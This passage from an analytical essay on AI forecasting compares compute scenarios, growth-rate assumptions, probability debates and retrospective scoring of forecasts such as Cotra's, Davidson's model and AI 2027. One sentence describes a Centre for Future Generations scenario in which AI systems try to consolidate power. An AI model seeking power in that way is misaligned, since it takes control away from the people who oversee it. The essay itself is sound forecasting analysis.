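Some of these exclusions are much firmer than others. The front-runner rule follows almost entirely from the definitions, since an American company a year ahead of everyone would also be a year ahead of China. The arms-race rule is a guess about governments, which might well start a race because they expect automated research soon. The team dropped scenarios with harmless open models, even though it found them plausible, because it thought misuse mattered more to policymakers. The number of surviving scenarios in which something happens therefore doesn't show how likely it is.

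Epoch AI avoided a large grid by moving its three inputs together.

| Quantity in 2030 | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training cluster | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released that year | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total models trained with over 10²⁶ FLOP | 61 | 235 | 528 |

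Three inputs with three values each would give 27 combinations, and Epoch AI presented three of them. In the aggressive scenario, AI is very profitable and many developers share in the boom. In the conservative one, only one or two developers keep training at the largest scale. Epoch AI did not include a boom that enriches only a few companies, but the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* has this as one of its five scenarios.

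The middle scenario is called "median," which suggests that the true outcome is as likely to be higher as lower. But it mostly extends past trends, and a trend alone can't establish a median. Epoch AI had some support for the label, because the average forecast of 13 staff members roughly matched its assumptions for two of the inputs.

Epoch AI also checked whether each combination of inputs made sense as a whole. It added up the power that all the projected training runs would need and found the 2030 total unreasonably high in the median and aggressive scenarios, even though each input had looked plausible separately. It then lowered its investment figures.

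### Attaching growth rates to a story

A scenario needs numbers before it can go into a compute-based model. The Centre for Future Generations wrote its stories first and then gave each one a growth rate for the largest training run. The rates range from 2.5x a year in the scenario where progress plateaus to 3.5x in the one where it takes off. The team then assumed that growth would slow over time, most sharply in the plateau scenario. Without that slowdown, six years at 3.5x a year would have raised the largest training run from 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024 to about 8 × 10²⁹ in 2030, eight times the size described as feasible in the team's source.

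Events in the stories change the rates further. Compute growth falls after a major AI accident in one scenario and after an invasion of Taiwan in another. In a third, it speeds up in 2031 and 2032 because AI systems are trying to consolidate power. Because these changes have stated causes, they are easier to dispute than an unexplained change from 3x to 2x. The starting rates all fall in a narrow range, between 2.5x and 3.5x, so no scenario begins with the 4x growth of recent years or with a severe slowdown.

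The plateau scenario also leaves open how much a given increase in compute will improve a model, which growth rates can't capture. A leading company bets on a training run with five times more compute than any public model has used. In one ending, the new model is only slightly better and investors pull out. In the other, the run succeeds and the technology soon spreads to hackers.

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, uses a single axis, the overall pace of progress. It bases part of each scenario on METR's time-horizon trend, assuming that the horizon doubles every seven months. In "Progress Continues" the doubling time stays the same. In "Progress Slows" each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, and in "Progress Accelerates" each takes 10% less time. In "Progress Stalls" the horizon doubles once more and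 then stops growing.

If the first doubling takes seven months, the horizon grows about 19-fold in four years in the slowing scenario, 116-fold in the steady one and 2,000-fold in the accelerating one. Hobbs and colleagues call the accelerating scenario's 10% speed-up per doubling "relatively arbitrary". They calculate that the capabilities in that scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling were 30% faster than the last, in 2034 if it were 3% faster, and in 2037 with no acceleration.

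A single axis for pace is easy to explain, but it combines causes that call for different responses. A shortage of electricity and a shortage of new ideas would both put the world in "Progress Slows", but a government could do something about the electricity. The OECD paper discusses compute, data and algorithms as separate uncertainties but doesn't combine them as scenario axes.

### A worked grid

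Crossing compute with algorithms keeps those causes apart. Take the four years from the end of 2028, around when several forecasters expect compute growth to slow. Let training compute grow either 4x or 2x a year. For algorithms, use three rules:

- They improve 3x a year whatever happens to compute.
- They improve in proportion to compute growth, measured in logarithms, so 3x a year when compute grows 4x and about 1.73x when it grows 2x.
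- AI speeds up the research, and they improve 9x a year.

These rates are illustrative, and the grid doesn't imply that any of them is likely. After four years, effective compute has multiplied by

(yearly compute growth × yearly algorithmic progress)⁴.

| Algorithms | Compute grows 4x a year | Compute grows 2x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 3x | 20,700 | 1,300 |
| In proportion to compute growth | 20,700 | 144 |
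| AI-accelerated, 9x | 1.7 million | 105,000 |

The first two rules give the same result while compute grows 4x a year, but their results differ ninefold if compute growth halves. The dispute over whether algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute therefore matters mainly to forecasters who expect compute growth to slow.

AI's contribution to research has a larger effect than the compute slowdown. Effective compute grows about five times as much with slow compute growth and AI-accelerated algorithms as with fast compute growth and ordinary algorithms. If algorithms improve 9x a year, effective compute still grows 12x a year when compute grows only 1.33x a year, roughly what better chips alone provide. Only fast compute growth combined with accelerated algorithms closes the six-order-of-magnitude gap from the earlier worked example within the four years.

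Whether the lower right cell is coherent depends on why compute slows. Investors are unlikely to lose faith in AI while it is tripling the yearly rate of algorithmic progress. The combination makes more sense if the cause is a power shortage, a blockade of Taiwan or a legal limit. It also requires AI researchers to make rapid progress while experiment compute grows slowly, and whether they can is disputed. Each value on an axis therefore needs a stated cause, since the same 2x can be plausible in a cell under one cause but not under another.

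The grid keeps every rate constant for four years, although AI's help with research would probably grow, and it measures effective compute rather than capability. Under Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of how the time horizon responds to effective compute, the horizon grows about tenfold in the smallest cell and about 670-fold in the largest.

### The climate dispute over probabilities

None of the six cells has a probability. Climate scientists argued for years about whether scenarios should have probabilities. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse-gas emissions over the twenty-first century. Researchers had produced the scenarios with six computer models and argued that nobody could assign a likelihood to any of them.

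The climate scientist Stephen Schneider disagreed, arguing in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (Schneider, 2001) that people who want to combat global warming must first assess how likely it is. Two months later, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, replied that researchers should study all possible outcomes and not try to guess the most likely one. Nakicenovic had led the work on the IPCC scenarios. Schneider and Mastrandrea (2005), in *Probabilistic assessment of "dangerous" climate change and emissions pathways*, later attempted the assessment Schneider had called for.

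Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) set out the disagreement in more detail in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, though with Nakicenovic as a co-author they were hardly neutral. They report the main argument on Schneider's side, that officials who get no probabilities from experts will invent their own for political reasons. They answer that expert probabilities can mislead under "deep uncertainty", when people don't know or can't agree on the right model, the probabilities of its inputs, or how to value the outcomes. People disagree about all three in AI forecasting.

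Lempert and colleagues accepted probabilities for some quantities. Researchers can estimate how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases by comparing simulations with temperature records going back to 1856. They have no comparable record for future technology, economic growth and policy, which change over time and depend on one another. Similarly, AI forecasters can use decades of data to put a range on chip price-performance, but they have very little evidence about how patient investors will be in 2029.

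Leaving out probabilities later led readers to badly misjudge how likely one climate scenario was. Researchers had designed RCP8.5, a very high-emissions pathway, to explore an unlikely and dangerous future, but many scientists, officials and journalists treated it as "business as usual". In *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected that the pathway would require coal use to increase about fivefold by the end of the century, and asked researchers to label it an unlikely worst case.

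AI scenarios can be misread in the same way. The OECD reports that its four scenarios contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026. A reader who sees "Progress Continues" in a later summary could easily mistake it for the expected path, although the original paper gives it no more weight than the others.

### Scenarios and Monte Carlo sampling

A Monte Carlo analysis draws thousands of random combinations of inputs, so it covers the space between the cells of a grid and gives extreme values less weight. This seems to avoid the problem unless the inputs are related and the forecaster draws them separately.

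Suppose a forecaster thinks two futures are equally likely after 2028. In the boom, compute grows 4x a year and AI speeds up algorithmic progress to 9x a year. In the slump, compute grows 2x a year and algorithmic progress slows in proportion. The grid gives a 1.7-million-fold increase in effective compute for the boom and a 144-fold increase for the slump, so there is a 50% chance of at least a millionfold increase.

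If a program instead draws compute growth and algorithmic progress independently from the same values, half of its runs combine one future's compute with the other's algorithms, a combination the forecaster had ruled out. The chance of a millionfold gain falls from 50% to 25%. The output is wrong because the draws leave out the connection between the two inputs, even though each input still has the range the forecaster believed in.

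Even when the connection is right, planning for the average can leave someone unprepared for both the boom and the slump. Averaging their growth in logarithms gives an increase of about 15,600-fold, which is 1/108 of the boom's increase and 108 times the slump's. The forecaster doesn't expect anything near that average.

Forecasters can fix this by sampling a scenario first and then sampling the inputs within it, or by specifying how the inputs vary together. Both methods require them to describe the scenarios. They should also show the separate clusters of results, because a single median hides them.

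Lempert and colleagues describe another use of the same random runs that doesn't require any belief about how likely they are. The analyst picks a plan, separates the runs where it works from those where it fails, and looks for what the failures have in common. Suppose a regulator's safety tests remain adequate until effective compute has grown 50,000-fold. In the grid, the tests fail in both cells where AI accelerates research and remain adequate in the other four, whether or not compute growth halves. The regulator should therefore watch for AI-accelerated research, because tracking data-centre construction would give it much less warning.

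### The case for each side

People who act on scenarios use probabilities whether or not they write them down. A minister who splits a fixed budget among four scenarios has judged how likely and how serious each one is. A researcher who has spent years studying chip production or algorithmic progress can probably judge this better. Written probabilities also let people learn from errors. If events that a forecaster rates at 20% happen half the time, the forecaster is clearly overconfident, but a scenario described only as "plausible" can't be shown to be wrong. This argument is strongest for near-term questions with clear answers, such as whether a company's compute will at least triple next year.

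The argument against assigning probabilities is that they can make an opinion look like a measurement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. The two targets are not identical, but a gap of 69 years suggests that the wording of a question can affect the answers more than the respondents' knowledge does. A probability assigned to a scenario several paragraphs long would be even less reliable.

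Adding detail to a scenario makes it less probable. If each of the Centre for Future Generations' nine answers had an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others, the exact combination would have only about a 13% chance, and adding dates and events would lower that further. A forecaster can give a useful probability for a single claim, such as "compute grows less than 2.5x a year from 2029 to 2032", but the probability of any one detailed storyline will always be small. The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning likelihoods but decided not to, because it wanted readers to think about the decisions that lead to each outcome.

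For many decisions it is enough to know whether a probability is above some threshold. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of harm if AI accelerates its own research. On expected cost alone, the precaution is worthwhile if the chance of acceleration exceeds 5%. Experts whose estimates run from 10% to 60% can agree to pay for it without settling their disagreement. The disagreement matters if their estimates fall on both sides of 5%, for example from 2% to 20%. Lempert and colleagues apply this approach to climate policy, mapping how likely severe damage and high climate variability would have to be before a government should abandon a particular plan for cutting emissions.

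In every scenario Epoch AI projects, developers have trained at least 61 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030, compared with the first few in 2025. Under any of these scenarios, a regulator who uses 10²⁶ FLOP to single out the most advanced models should expect to raise that threshold or supervise many more companies.

The choice of scenarios is subjective too, as Lempert and colleagues admit. Analysts pick the models, the ranges and the plans to test, and a plan that succeeds in every scenario tested may fail in one that nobody thought to include. Lempert and colleagues also consider ordinary probability forecasts more useful when the science is well understood or when there are few ways to hedge.

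### What the field still lacks

The RAND review, published in April 2026, found that neither approach had been tested much. No forecast of artificial general intelligence has reached its predicted date, so nobody has a track record of predicting it. A few teams build the influential models, and Sarma and colleagues found no systematic attempt by outsiders to reproduce Cotra's or Davidson's results or to challenge their assumptions. Modest changes in some inputs move the forecast date by decades.

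More models would help only if they were independent. For example, Kwa's simplified version of the AI Futures Model can't be used to check the original's compute path after 2030, because Kwa reused that path.

Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to organise scenarios and asking conditional questions, such as how a timeline would change under a different investment or diplomatic policy. They note that an official cannot infer from a 20% chance of some event whether a particular action would raise or lower that chance. They also want governments to choose in advance the signals that would make them reconsider their plans, such as AI systems completing multi-week software projects alone or automating more than half of AI research.

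One limitation of the review is that language models wrote most of its text, which the researchers then checked and revised. It also largely assumes that investment and scaling continue and does not develop a long-stagnation scenario, so it is less useful for the slow-compute half of the grid.

### Policy as an axis

Governments and AI companies can deliberately change how fast compute or capability grows, so a forecast written for them should treat policy as a scenario axis. An investor may want to know how likely a limit on AI development is to pass. That estimate is of little help to a government deciding whether to pass the limit, which needs to know what would happen with and without it.

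The Centre for Future Generations included an international safety agreement among its nine parameters, defined as a binding agreement among at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, that restricts the development of models above some threshold. The outcome is uncertain even after an agreement passes. In one of the Centre's endings, AI research continues on a steady, controlled path, while in another, competition pushes developers back towards larger training runs. A policy axis therefore needs a value for an agreement that breaks down.

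On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that AI companies agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's article *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, so the proposal would work differently from a fixed cap on compute.

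A forecaster could model this as a series of gates. Suppose effective compute may grow a hundredfold between gates, and developers spend a year at each one proving that their safeguards work. If they start that work only on arrival, the time from one gate to the next is

2 ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth in effective compute) + 1 year.

With effective compute growing 12x a year, as in the upper left of the grid, each cycle takes about 2.9 years and average growth falls to about 5x a year. With AI-accelerated algorithms and 36x growth, a cycle takes 2.3 years and average growth falls to about 7.5x. The accelerated case's annual growth factor is three times as large without the gates, but only 1.5 times as large with them. The gates slow progress most where it is fastest, so they reduce the effect of a wrong guess about AI acceleration. Modelling the policy as a drop in compute growth from 4x to 2x would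 miss this effect.

The result depends on what the companies measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where he published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text.

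If Kaplan is right, a limit on perplexity could hold back pre-training while companies moved compute to reinforcement learning and capability kept rising. The calculation above would then overstate the delay, because it assumes the gates stop all growth in effective compute. The policy axis would need at least three values: no limit, a limit that restrains only text prediction, and a limit that restrains capability as a whole.

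## How earlier assumptions compared with what happened

Cotra published her growth assumptions in 2020 and Davidson published his in 2023, so there are now several years of data to check them against. The dates their models gave for transformative AI and full automation are still years away, so the data are a much better test of the growth rates than of their estimates of how much compute such AI will need.

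### Growth rates in the biological anchors model

In 2022 the organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked superforecasters, people with strong records on short-range questions, to forecast several quantities for which Cotra had assumed values. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares their forecasts with Cotra's assumptions. The table converts both to yearly growth and adds Epoch AI's later measurements.

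| Yearly growth | Cotra, after 2025 | Superforecasters | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 1.2x to 1.4x | 1.5x | about 3x |
| Compute per dollar | 1.3x | 1.2x | about 1.35x |
| Spending on the largest training run | 1.4x | 1.1x | about 2.6x |
| Effective compute | about 2.5x | about 2x | 11x to 12x |

Astral Codex Ten puts Cotra's expected growth higher, at 3.6x a year, probably because she expected spending to climb quickly to a $1 billion training run by 2025 and then slow down. The superforecasters' rates for price and spending are averages up to 2050, so they could still prove right over the whole period. But they expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, and Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that one had already cost more. With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a median forecast of about 2090 instead of 2050.

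Underestimated algorithmic progress accounts for over half of Cotra's shortfall, measured in logarithms. She relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown (2020), who found that the compute needed to match the 2012 image-recognition network AlexNet fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7x a year. She then lowered the rate to about 1.3x a year because she expected progress to be harder towards a broad goal than on a narrow benchmark. About two-thirds of the gap between 1.3x and the measured 3x a year comes from the AlexNet data, and one-third from her adjustment. Cotra said she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

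Cotra also started with too low an estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, and in 2022 she raised it nearly tenfold. She had based it on an outdated chip and rental prices that large companies don't pay, and had underestimated how fully developers use their chips. An error of that size moves the forecast by about two and a half years if effective compute grows 2.5x a year, and by about eleven months if it grows 12x a year.

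### Whether the structure was wrong too

A rough calculation isolates the effect of the growth rates in Cotra's model. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020, and her most heavily weighted anchor requires 3 × 10³⁴, a gap of 11.5 orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows 2.5x a year, it closes this gap in 29 years, around 2049, which is close to the model's median. At 12x a year, the gap closes in under 11 years, around 2031. Correcting only the growth rates therefore makes the date almost two decades earlier.

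*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that growth rates were easier to estimate than the compute the target needs, and that Cotra got the latter seriously wrong. There is little evidence on this yet. By the same arithmetic, effective compute passed the lifetime anchor's central estimate of 10²⁸ FLOP around 2025 without producing transformative AI, but Cotra had given that anchor only 5% of the weight. The higher anchors remain untested. At 12x annual growth, each tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by about 11 months, so the corrected forecast could look reasonable even if the requirement were badly wrong.

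A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that if social pressure had already set a respectable date, a forecaster who used the right rate of algorithmic progress might have adjusted another assumption to keep that date. Nobody can check this, but it is a reason to be cautious about retrospectives that change one number and hold the rest fixed.

In 2022, Cotra brought her median forecast for transformative AI forward to 2040 and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%, mostly because she had changed her view of what AI would have to be able to do. Her most important reason was that AI able to automate most machine-learning research might be enough, since it could then speed up progress towards automating the rest of science. She had also come to doubt that such AI would need expensive training on long tasks. She did not cite a faster measured rate of algorithmic progress.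 She admitted that her growth forecasts were simple trendlines she had not thought about much, and she expected investment to push progress above them.

### The 2025 update of the Full Takeoff Model

According to Astral Codex Ten, John Crox updated Davidson's model in 2025 with Epoch AI's data. He raised the assumed growth in effective compute from about 2.5x a year to about 12x. He also lowered the estimate of effective compute needed for full automation, based on what existing AI could already do.

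Crox judged that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and estimated their effective compute at 10²⁷ FLOP, measured against 2022 algorithms. In Davidson's model, automating all tasks takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute than automating 1% of them. Starting from 2.5%, about 5.3 orders of magnitude remain, which puts full automation at 2 × 10³² FLOP instead of 10³⁶.

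| Settings | Full economic automation |
|---|---|
| Original interactive model | 2040 |
| Faster growth only | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

Crox then built three scenarios, with full automation in 2026, 2027–28 and 2035, and gave an overall mean of 2030. The faster growth rates were measured, but the 2.5% is a judgement based on interviews with AI researchers and on METR tests in which the best models matched people working for about four hours on machine-learning problems.

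In Davidson's model, each doubling of research inputs gives 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. In his growth update, Crox kept that figure and raised the growth of research inputs from 18% a year to 140%, which reproduces the measured efficiency growth of 3x a year. If he had kept inputs growing at 18%, each doubling would have had to give more than six doublings of efficiency. Both versions fit the past, but AI researchers would speed up progress far more in the second. Crox kept 1.25 because Epoch AI's research supports values near it.

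In Crox's central scenario, AI companies' revenue grew 3x to 10x in 2025. The combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI actually grew about 4.8x. Companies in that scenario also trained their 2027 models in data centres costing about $10 billion, but OpenAI's Abilene site alone was due to cost $22–28 billion in 2026. Crox has acknowledged that his $10 billion figure was too low. In the aggressive scenario, AI could automate all tasks at the end of 2026, and it is not close to doing so.

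### Scoring *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* gave dated figures for benchmarks, compute, revenue and other quantities, so readers can compare it with what happened, though its authors never claimed that events would follow the story exactly. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which makes this comparison and expresses each result as a pace relative to the scenario. A pace of 75% means that progress expected to take nine months took twelve.

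Overall progress was about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted when the graders averaged within categories, such as compute and revenue, and then across them. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, and their median is 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the predictions were about compute, which ran closer to schedule than most of the other quantities. This suggests that the scenario's predictions about inputs were more accurate than its predictions about what those inputs would achieve.

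The scenario, published in April 2025, placed its takeoff between January and December 2027, 21 to 33 months later. At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, reaching takeoff would take 32 to 51 months, which moves it to between late 2027 and mid-2029. The graders then allowed for slower growth in compute and staff, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

In August 2026 the project repeated the exercise and estimated the pace at 70% to 90%, depending on the metrics and averaging method. Part of the rise may come from changes in what the project measured. The graders dropped expired predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores and the late-2025 compute figures, and began scoring public and internal AI systems separately.

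The score for coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, shows how a wrong starting estimate can distort measured progress. The AI Futures Project overestimated uplift in early 2025, before METR published a study in which AI tools slowed developers down. Its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025, so uplift appeared to have barely moved, although the project thought it had risen significantly. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, one of the graders said this accounted for most of the very low uplift score of 17%.

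Several predictions failed outright:

- The public worries about AI much less than the scenario assumed, according to the survey the authors had chosen as their measure. They called this their biggest error and wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey.
- The Chinese government has not merged the country's AI projects or made acquiring compute an overriding priority, as it does in the scenario's mid-2026 chapter.
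- The leading companies have not secured their systems against criminal hackers and insiders to the standard the scenario describes.
- The leading American company was at most two months ahead of its rivals in early 2026, not three to nine.

Stretching the scenario's whole timeline by one factor assumes that every predicted event that hasn't happened is only late. A benchmark that rises at 70% of the expected speed will reach its target later, but a government that hasn't merged its AI projects may never do so, and a measure of pace can't describe that kind of failure.

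The coding predictions were more accurate. *AI 2027* forecast that in mid-2025 agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 82% at the end of September.

### How forecasters' dates moved

The scenario's authors moved their forecasts both earlier and later. Lifland's median for AGI went from 2032 in December 2024 to 2031 in April 2025, then to 2033 in July after corrections to the timelines model. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had estimated longer timelines for *AI 2027*, says the authors' forecasts moved gradually towards its own during 2025 and then abruptly back in early 2026.

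By April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland had already both moved their medians for the Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier, Kokotajlo's to mid-2028. The AI Futures Project cited METR's revised task set and strong results from Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 as reasons for estimating faster growth in time horizons. Kokotajlo also cut the required horizon from three years to one, which saves about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new doubling time of four months. Assuming simple exponential growth, about a third of his shift therefore came from the shorter required horizon and the rest from expecting faster progress.

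The August update moved the dates only slightly. Kokotajlo's estimates for coding uplift show why. He put present uplift at 2x, assumed that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and set the milestone at 20x:

log₂(19 ÷ 1) × 5 months ≈ 21 months.

That gives spring 2028, close to the April forecast. Progress in early 2026 had already moved the forecast, and the new method gave mostly the same result.

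Other forecasters changed their minds for similar reasons. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt expected time horizons to double about every 170 days for two years. He later wrote in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research) that he had raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%.

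### The 2025 forecasting survey

The AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, asked 421 people in late 2024 and early 2025 to forecast where AI would be a year later. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast | Result |
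|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
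| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Survey respondents forecast benchmarks fairly well and revenue badly. Part of the revenue error came from the survey's starting figure, which was from August 2024. By the end of that year, revenue was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure, while revenue grew to 4.8 times its end-of-2024 level. The outdated starting figure and the low growth estimate each lowered the forecast by a factor of about 1.4, so actual revenue was almost double the forecast.

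People who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected them later, so accuracy over one year was weak evidence of whose long-range view was better. Cotra, who finished third, wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she too was somewhat optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

### What a plain trend would have predicted

The survey didn't include a forecast that simply extended past growth, but such forecasts are easy to reconstruct. Epoch AI did this in April 2026 and found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to some date, checked the predictions against the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. A single straight line predicted best only on WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to write working code and no outside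 tools. The other three measures mostly test coding and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies can easily train models with reinforcement learning.

The size of the error depends on when the forecaster extrapolated the trend. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the best score on its index rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Extending the earlier trend from April 2024 to August 2026 would have predicted a gain of 19 points. The actual gain was about 35, and models had passed the level predicted for August 2026 by mid-2025.

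Researchers noticed the break only after it had happened. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which developed the method behind the index, had described frontier progress in 2025 as a steady line. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* suggests that the acceleration may partly be an artefact of measurement, because companies train models for the kinds of test used in both the index and METR's horizon. WeirdML's steady trend is consistent with this explanation, but WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

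Forecasters can also overcorrect after missing an acceleration. In January 2026 Cotra forecast that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, slightly above the long-run trend, which implied somewhat under 20. Weeks later METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra then called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) and raised it to over 100 hours. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues at METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours. They used newer and harder tasks, so the comparison is loose, but the January forecast looks closer than the revision.

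Short trends can be a worse basis for forecasts than long ones. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, notes that Anthropic's revenue had been growing at an annual rate of about 85x. If that growth continued, the company's revenue would equal world GDP by early 2028.

Extrapolating existing trends would have predicted Cotra's inputs surprisingly well. OpenAI had reported in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.6 months, or about 10x a year. Multiplying that by the 1.7x yearly algorithmic improvement measured at AlexNet-level performance gives effective compute growth of 17x a year, compared with a measured rate of 11x to 12x. With Cotra's most heavily weighted anchor, the forecast would have been around 2029 or 2030. It would have overestimated compute growth and underestimated algorithmic progress, and these errors would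 have partly cancelled. Cotra had reasons to expect slower growth, but in this case they made her forecast worse.

### How much a few cases can prove

These cases all come from one AI boom and depend heavily on the same few companies, so they are not independent. When reasoning models arrived and investment rose, almost every slow forecast looked worse at once. Even if trends and scenarios had been compared in four independent cases, an approach with a 50% chance of winning each one would have won all four one time in 16.

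The scenario and trend-extrapolation approaches overlapped. Cotra adjusted trends by judgement, and *AI 2027* built its compute path largely from past growth rates, so its good compute score is partly a success for trend extrapolation. The graded forecasts are also the famous ones, so nobody knows how many obscure scenarios failed completely.

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, chose which predictions to drop and decided how to average the rest. It published its figures and admitted its errors, so others can check the work, but the choice of average alone moved February's pace from about 65% to 84%. The grading date also matters. In spring 2026, *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* counted a different AI forecast's sketch of about $100 billion in yearly AI revenue as a miss. By August, OpenAI and Anthropic together had passed that figure.

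A better comparison would have trend extrapolators and scenario writers answer the same questions on the same day, with someone else grading the answers. The AI Digest has already opened a survey for 2026. Its organisers could add one entry that mechanically extends each past trend and another from a team that has written a scenario, both fixed before the year begins. Several years of results would still cover only short-range forecasts, but they would show whether either approach can predict a change in growth.
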